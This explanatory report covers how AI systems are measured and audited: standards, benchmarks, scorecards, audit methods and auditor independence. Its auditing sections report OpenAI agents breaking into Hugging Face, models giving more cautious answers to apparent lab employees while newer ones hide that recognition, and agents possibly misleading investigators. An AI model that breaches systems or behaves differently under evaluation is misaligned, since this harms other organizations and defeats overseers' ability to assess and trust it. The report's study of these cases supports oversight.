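Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. In its reply, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that industry should have a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

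The questionnaire does not resolve the complaint because it counts experts without showing who writes the text, and the "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders cannot check either point because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission had no official statistics on experts' affiliations and argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission (2026) reply.

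Public-interest groups have some influence. The EU funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 group responsible for quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group. But ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average for all its standards work, and the trade unions receive €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that slow procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

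Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They can advise on the law but do not draft or vote. The Commission can, however, refuse to cite a finished standard. It had already decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not serve as the quality-management standard because its concept of risk and overall purpose were too different. ISO management standards generally treat risk in relation to an organization's objectives, so a developer could manage that risk well and still neglect the risks to people's health, safety and rights that concern the AI Act.

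### NIST's voluntary framework

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It involves no national ballot and sets no pass mark. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests that organizations define acceptable limits for a system's performance and record why they chose their metrics. It also suggests that they list the metrics they rejected and explain which risks they will not measure.

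Those records could be useful to an outside forum. If a lender had considered measuring wrongly refused applicants and decided against it, a regulator could ask why. But the framework does not require the lender to keep such records or show them to anyone. The playbook recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which leaves that decision to the organization too.

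This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank use the same framework for very different systems, but it also allows two banks to follow the framework and produce figures that can't be compared. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterward.

### AILuminate, a common safety benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It produces comparable figures on how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. An MLCommons working group with members from industry, universities and civil society chose its 12 hazard categories, which include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy violations, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine.

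The first version had about 24,000 prompts, half of them for practice and half hidden for official tests. MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to a system and collects its answers. A set of AI models trained to recognize unsafe answers then checks the system's answers against the benchmark's written rules. This makes it affordable to grade thousands of answers, but the models can make mistakes, as the AI judge of cultural images did.

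Most of the grades depend on how a system compares with a reference built from small, openly available models. If the reference gave 240 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts, or 2 percent, the grades would work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers are unsafe | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
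| Good | From half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

"Good" means about as safe as the reference, so a less safe reference would make the grade easier to earn. The working group set these thresholds and did not base them on an estimate of how much harm the public will accept. In the first published results, OpenAI's GPT-4o received Good, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Very Good, and no system received Excellent.

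A grade covers single requests in the listed categories. It does not show how a system behaves over a long conversation, when someone tries hard to bypass its safeguards, or when it acts as an agent. It also does not measure how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers, because the prompts are deliberately hazardous. A chatbot that refused every request would give no unsafe answers and earn an Excellent, so a buyer also needs a test of whether the system is useful.

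### Three public scorecards

The AILuminate benchmark grades a system's answers, while scorecards usually grade the company, including what it publishes and how it makes decisions. Three recent scorecards cover many of the same developers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use. Its 2025 edition gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but part of the drop may reflect new indicators and newly added companies rather than greater secrecy.

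The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and a panel of outside experts used it to give developers letter grades. Experts can assess the quality of a safety policy, which a checklist of disclosures does not measure. But their grades depend more on personal judgment, and another panel might be stricter.

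The AI Pluralism Index measures how far affected people can shape a company's objectives, safeguards and releases. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* gives equal weight to four "pillars": participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Each indicator receives a score from 0 to 1, based on public documents or outside evaluations. A public consultation counts only if the company also published what it did with the responses. Support for a language counts only if the company provides at least three of these four in that language: the interface, help pages, policies and safety information, and a channel for appeals.

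| | Transparency Index (2025) | AI Safety Index (December 2025) | AI Pluralism Index (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public information and companies' own reports | Public information and a survey of companies | Public documents and outside evaluations |
| How companies can respond | Submit a report and contest scores | Answer the survey | Challenge a score in public, as anyone can |
| OpenAI | 35 out of 100 | C+ | 0.32 out of 1 |
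| Anthropic | 46 out of 100 | C+ | 0.20 out of 1 |
| Google | 41 out of 100 | C | 0.15 to 0.17 out of 1 |

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on transparency and behind it on pluralism, so each company can cite the index that flatters it.

### How weights and missing evidence change a score

An overall score depends on how much each part counts. Suppose developer X scores 80 on disclosure and 40 on safeguards, and developer Y scores 50 and 65. X has the higher average if the two parts count equally, but Y does if safeguards count twice as much as disclosure.

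| Weights for disclosure and safeguards | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
| 40% and 60% | 56 | 59 |

X leads when the two components have equal weight, but Y leads when disclosure counts for 40 percent and the other component for 60. The two tie when disclosure counts for about 45.5 percent, so a small change in weights can reverse their order. An index could publish the weight at which the order changes next to its ranking, to show readers how fragile the ranking is.

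An average also lets a strong score on disclosure make up for weak safeguards. A buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum for each part. X would fail a minimum of 50 under any weighting. For purchasing and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends minimums for the overall score, each pillar and the amount of evidence available.

Scores also need a common scale before anyone averages them. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) reports that some fairness metrics for recommender systems cannot reach the ends of their supposed range. If a metric is meant to run from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair) but can only produce values from 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is two-thirds of the way from the best possible score to the worst. Other metrics stayed close to 0 however unfair the recommendations were, so almost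 any system would appear fair.

Missing evidence can matter even more than weights. Suppose a developer meets 5 of 10 indicators, fails 2, and has published nothing about the other 3. Mushkani's index allows three ways to score this:

- If unknowns count as failures, the score is 5 ÷ 10 = 50 percent.
- If unknowns are left out, the score is 5 ÷ 7 = 71 percent.
- If unknowns count as successes, the score is 8 ÷ 10 = 80 percent.

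Leaving undisclosed items out of a score gives developers a reason not to disclose failures. Suppose a developer passes five of ten items, fails two and discloses nothing about the other three. Its score is 5 ÷ 7 = 71 percent. If it revealed that it failed one of the three, its score would drop to 5 ÷ 8 = 63 percent. Counting unknowns as failures removes that penalty, but it gives a company with good unpublished practices the same score as a company without them.

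The pluralism scores in the table above leave out indicators for which the pilot had no evidence. It had evidence on only about 40 percent of the indicators for OpenAI and 28 percent for Anthropic. If that evidence is spread evenly over the four pillars, counting every unknown indicator as a failure gives OpenAI about 0.13 and Anthropic 0.06. Counting every unknown as a success gives them 0.73 and 0.78, which reverses their order. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how little companies document than of which one involves the public most.

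The answers to the four practical questions differ for each kind of shared measure:

| | Formal standard | NIST framework | AILuminate | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | National bodies, by committee and vote | Each organization that uses it | An MLCommons working group | The index's authors |
| Who gathers the evidence? | The developer or an outside assessor | The organization | MLCommons | The authors, partly from companies |
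| Who sees it? | The developer, the assessor and sometimes a regulator | Whoever the organization chooses | MLCommons, with grades for the public | Everyone, apart from any private replies |
| Who can act on it? | A regulator, if a law relies on the standard | The organization | Buyers and the developer | Buyers, investors and legislators |

### Goodhart's law

Once a score affects sales or reputation, companies have a reason to raise it by any available means. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

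Public benchmark questions circulate online and can end up in training data, whether or not anyone intends it, which can inflate models' scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems written to match a popular mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 percent on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so a public test does not always inflate scores.

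Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score can gain points without improving its models. If 27 equally good variants have scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

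Scorecards based on documents have a different weakness. A company might publish a policy for handling complaints and never handle any. Mushkani acknowledges that companies could game the pluralism index in this way, and gives independent audits more credit than companies' descriptions of themselves. The index also limits the reward for large numbers. It scores a count *c*, such as the number of consultations, as

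*score = log(1 + c) ÷ log(1 + r)*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *r* is a high reference count, the 95th percentile among the companies. If *r* is 99, a company gets half the credit for 9 consultations and needs 90 more for the other half. Padding the list soon stops paying, although the first few token consultations become worth more.

### Hidden and changing tests

The usual defense against memorization is to keep the test secret. In early evaluations of face recognition, NIST gave researchers one part of the data to develop their algorithms and held back the other part for supervised tests, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*. AILuminate's hidden prompts serve the same purpose.

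Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults. Affected people can't correct a rubric they can't read, so they have to trust whoever wrote the questions. Publishing the definitions, the scoring rules and a sample of questions allows some outside scrutiny. A developer can also gradually work out what does well on a secret test by submitting many versions and seeing each score. Limiting the number of attempts and publishing every result would address both this problem and the selective reporting on Chatbot Arena.

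A test's owner can also replace its questions regularly, but then scores from different years are hard to compare. Suppose a developer's model scores 70 one year and its successor scores 60 on the next year's questions. The successor may be worse, or the questions may be harder. If the old model scores 55 on the new questions, the successor has improved by 5 points. Rerunning old models allows this comparison, but it costs money and requires access to models that the developer may have withdrawn.

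Using many different tests makes it harder to train for any one of them. At the NIST workshop in 2021, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company had found many somewhat reliable tests more useful than a few very reliable ones. But a larger set costs more to run, and anyone who wants a single grade must again decide how much weight to give each test. Even a large, secret set of tests measures only the version of the system the developer submits, which may differ from the one customers use.

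## How an independent audit works and what it can establish

In an audit, a qualified outsider examines a company's systems, records and claims, and reports whether the claims are true or the company meets a standard. A benchmark operator usually has to take the developer's word for which version of a system it is testing, but an auditor can ask for records that show the version. The auditor can also ask who approved the release and what they knew at the time.

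*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into two tasks. Verification checks a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or analyzes properties of a system or the company that runs it. Several authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain from a growing demand for audits, but they say openly that most current assessments can prove little.

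### Three kinds of review

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its rules, while an adequacy assessment examines whether those rules and the developer's safeguards are good enough. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as how many software flaws it can find, and doesn't have to involve the developer's rules.

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains one rule about hacking. Before each public release, staff must give the model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and they may release it if it solves fewer than 50. The developer released four models last year, which solved 22, 31, 38 and 44 tasks. Its records are complete, so it passes a compliance audit.

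An adequacy assessor reads the same rule and finds two faults. The rule covers only public releases, so employees used the newest model for three months before anyone tested it. The rule also allows only one attempt per task, but a real attacker would keep trying. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The assessor orders a capability evaluation with ten attempts per task. The newest model solves 81 tasks, and the developer fails the adequacy assessment even though it followed its own rules.

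| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did staff test every released model and apply the limit of 50? | Does the rule keep the risk of misuse acceptably low? | How many tasks can the model solve in ten attempts? |
| Main evidence | Test logs and release approvals | The rule, the reasons for it, and how people use the models | New tests |
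| Result | Pass | Fail | 81 of 100 |

A model that scores 81 is not necessarily unsafe. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. The assessor therefore has to weigh abilities against controls, and there is no agreed way to do it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for frontier developers, calls adequacy arguably the most important thing to assess, and the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists. It proposes that legislators require the assessment first and let regulators write minimum criteria afterward. Until those criteria exist, two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

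### From scope to follow-up

An audit can go through nine steps, and a developer can affect the result at every one of them, often without breaking a rule.

| Step | What the auditor does | What the developer could withhold or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agrees which systems, risks and dates to examine | Leave out a riskier internal model or an awkward month |
| Criteria | Chooses the standard and the metrics | Press for its own policy or favorite test |
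| Access | Obtains models, records and interviews | Supply selected documents, or supply them late |
| Testing and interviews | Runs tests and questions staff | Submit an unusually safe configuration, or coach the staff |
| Findings | Compares the evidence with the criteria | Dispute how serious a fault is |
| Developer's reply | Invites corrections of fact | Use the corrections to soften the conclusions |
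| Opinion | States a conclusion and how confident it is | Push for wording that buyers will read as general approval |
| Publication | Releases a full or shortened report | Redact it, delay it or quote only the good parts |
| Follow-up | Checks whether the developer fixed the faults | Change the system without telling the auditor |

An audit can mislead readers about its scope even when every finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor may confirm that a public chatbot is well controlled while employees use an internal version with fewer limits and more tools. Or the chatbot may be secure while the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are vulnerable. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the chatbot's safeguards. Brundage and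 colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware. A gap in the records of computing use might point to a model the company hasn't disclosed.

The choice of risks to audit matters as much as the choice of systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Even an excellent audit of hacking risk would not help an applicant whom a credit model wrongly rejects, but the developer could still advertise that it had passed an independent audit.

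A model may behave differently during testing depending on who seems to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not think it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use cannot anticipate new problems. An auditor could sample ordinary use, run designed tests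 as well, and compare the results.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors of fact in a draft audit report without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. In the hacking example, changing "83 tasks" to "81 tasks" would correct a fact, while changing "inadequate" to "has room for improvement" would soften a conclusion. If the auditor publishes a list of what changed after the developer saw the draft, readers can judge whether the changes were only factual corrections.

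The opinion also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models, filters and the tools a model can use. They propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true, which requires the auditor to write the assumptions down. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, similarly recommends disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the version tested.

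### A prototype assurance process

Few assessors follow a common procedure. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure and reports a trial of it. The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where it covers both a company's records and the processes that produce them. In the paper's usage, an audit mostly looks for failures after a system is in use, while assurance can happen at any stage and aims to help the organization improve.

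The team set five requirements. The process had to cover both how people build a system and what results it produces, include all the stakeholders, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works. The prototype has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix sets out what each stakeholder should do at each stage of the system's life.
- An interview protocol contains questions for each of them, from the organization's leaders to end users and affected people.
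- A maturity matrix is a rubric of good practice for every stage, from the first case for building the system to monitoring it in use.
- A report template turns the results into findings and recommendations.

An assessor auditing a tool that allocates housing assistance might ask managers why they wanted it, developers where the data came from, and applicants whether they knew how to challenge a decision. Conflicting answers could reveal faults that no test of the model could, such as an appeals process that managers describe but no applicant has heard of.

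Kim and colleagues applied the prototype to two real systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a housing assistance tool at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They reported that the process was usable in both organizations and uncovered problems specific to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

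The evidence is preliminary, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The team that designed the process also ran both trials, and the experts assessed how usable it seemed but did not run it themselves. A harder test would have two outside teams assess the same system separately and compare their reports. Neither trial involved a frontier developer, which would have more secrets to protect and more to lose from a bad report.

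### What each level of access allows

Auditors work with very different amounts of help. The NTIA describes a range from "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's cooperation, to "white box" audits with substantial access to its models and processes. Four levels of access are common in discussions of AI:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
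|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the system as a customer would | A particular fault exists | Whether other versions share it |
| Programming interface with special permissions | Run thousands of automated tests, compare versions and switch off safety filters | How often these versions fail on the tests, and how much the filters help | Why the system fails, and whether managers act on test results |
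| Internal documents and staff | Check test logs, decisions and incident records | Whether the company did what it says it did | Whether the documents are complete |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities | What the model could do in the hands of a determined user | How the company uses and controls the model |

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a serious audit requires more than sending a model requests and reading its answers. An auditor with the model's weights can search for failures far more effectively and can study how the model arrives at an answer. Information about the training data, the company's methods and its internal tests helps the auditor examine how the developer built the system and decide what to test. The paper concludes that auditors should always disclose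 what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results without knowing it.

A single harmful answer proves that a model has a fault, but a model can still have faults after a long test finds none. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.3 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate just below 0.3 percent would still produce nearly 3,000 harmful answers in every million similar requests. People who want harmful answers also do not choose their requests at random, so they may get harmful answers more often than the auditor would.

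Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into four "AI Assurance Levels":

- *Limited*: a few weeks or months on one system, with special access through a programming interface and a little internal information.
- *Moderate*: several months or more, with deeper access to models, internal records and staff. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.
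- *High*: several years, with full access to the models and authority to look into any area of concern.
- *Very high*: continuous checks designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

Auditors at the two lower levels, limited and moderate, can find mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered limited the highest level that audits had reached and thought moderate could be ready by mid-2026. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, and most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. A favorable report from that period is therefore weak evidence against deliberate concealment.

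Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He also wants the audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team. That would make a thorough audit expensive and more than most existing organizations could carry out.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier developers, accepts that outsiders can confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts". It wants their assessments to be secure, to suit a specific purpose and to complement the companies' own work. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Every additional person with access to weights or training methods adds to the risk of a leak, and a published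 account of a dangerous test could help someone misuse a model.

Companies can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph why it was redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarize information that the company cannot share directly. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the complete report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

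Giving the regulator the complete report matters most, because the regulator can then judge whether a redaction protects confidential information or just the developer's reputation. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that no confidentiality agreement should be able to keep an assessor's findings from regulators.

### Who pays, who chooses and who gets invited back

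Companies still produce most of the evidence about their own safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, as a warning from finance about what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

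In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the evaluation. The signatories also ask companies to admit several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

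These conditions cover ownership and fees better than careers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, for omitting recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot address evaluators' fear that they won't be invited back after a harsh report. Such ties give an evaluator a reason to be lenient but are not evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Independence rules exist because outsiders can rarely obtain that evidence.

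Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common assessment fund. If the fund also assigned the auditors, no developer could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. A developer could still refuse to let the auditor in, so the fund would work much better alongside a legal duty to grant access. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle both funding and accreditation.

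On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become friends, but also thinks auditors need access to people above all. Short postings and a second team that never visits the office might preserve some distance.

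Amodei's terms would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That goes too far, since some details could help an attacker. Edwards raises a more practical concern that companies will decide what to redact on political and commercial grounds. An outside arbitrator who could read the disputed passages would address that concern.

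### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with OpenAI to investigate the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

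Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI chose which dates the review would cover. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage extended, how well the company investigated it, and whether its planned remedies were sound. METR could therefore describe the agents' conduct, but it had no mandate to conduct a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment of the company.

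| OpenAI granted | OpenAI did not grant |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning | Use of the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine researchers | A look at OpenAI's own report before publication |
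| Other OpenAI models to help with the analysis | |

The return visits produced much better evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, the company supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a developer chooses which documents they see, although it fails if the developer has filtered both the messages and the transcripts.

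Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the incident. METR caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that they had presented a misleading picture.

METR was free to publish the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. This gives the public some protection, because readers would know if OpenAI had redacted something METR considered important.

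METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims. The disclosure is unusually candid for an auditor, and it supports Bak-Coleman's point about future access, since METR felt the pressure even though it had refused payment.

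According to The Decoder, METR had proposed going further by having independent researchers carry out such investigations, or at least review them, and examine how training gave rise to the behavior. The seven questions did not cover the behavior's origins in training.

### Researchers who test without permission

Researchers who audit a system without the developer's invitation can choose their own questions and decide what to publish. But they usually have to work with the public product, and the developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue, especially if its terms of use forbid audits.

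Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbors" for third-party evaluations. These are promises by a developer or legislature that researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules will not face legal action or lose access. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections concern software security and that the law should explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and discrimination. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving a gap in liability.

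Researchers who find a flaw in a model also need to know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the workshop that security testers have settled rules for reporting a flaw, while AI researchers mostly just publish a paper. A flaw may affect every organization that deploys the model, so telling only the developer could leave a bank or hospital exposed. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure that includes a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw.

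The arrangements differ in who controls the evidence:

| | METR at OpenAI | Assurance prototype | Uninvited research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | METR and OpenAI, through the agreed questions | The prototype's designers | The researcher |
| Who gathers the evidence? | OpenAI supplies it, and METR analyzes it | The assessor, from interviews and records | The researcher, from the public product |
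| Who sees it? | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | The organization, and anyone it shares the report with | Whoever the researcher tells |
| Who can act on it? | OpenAI | The organization | The developer, deployers and any regulator that takes an interest |

None of the three requires a regulator to read the findings or the developer to fix a fault. Some laws require audits, and the results of those audits are a better guide to what happens when a company cannot opt out.

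## What required audits have shown in hiring and on large platforms

New York City and the European Union have required outside audits long enough to show results. New York's Local Law 144 covers automated tools employers use in hiring and promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, including the AI systems that recommend posts and videos. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so OpenAI will also have to hire an auditor.

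### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. The employer or agency using the tool is responsible for complying, even if another company developed it.

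The auditor compares groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, using this metric:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group*

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for an interview. The selection rates are 30 and 50 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

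An impact ratio of 0.6 is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer can publish such a ratio and keep using the tool without violating the local law, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The impact ratio compares selection rates and does not measure whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. It is also unreliable for small groups. If a tool gives every candidate the same 40 percent chance of selection, and 10 women and 10 men apply, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about two times in three.

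The employer's choice of data matters as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the published results disclose this. The 200 applicants in the example might have applied over two years:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.33 |
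| Second year | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Both years | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |

An audit of the second year alone would report perfect parity. Leaving out the first year may be fair if the developer fixed the tool in between, but a reader who knows only that a year is missing cannot tell whether that happened. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met while building software for these audits.

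### What 391 employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent).

An employer that posts nothing may still be obeying the law. It may use no automated tool, or one the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read every application can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

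The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. The 18 audits would mean 45 percent compliance if 40 employers used them, but 6 percent if 300 did.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools select groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the tools were exempt. The published audits would look the same whether the law worked because employers stopped using these tools or failed because they reclassified them.

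### The Comptroller's review

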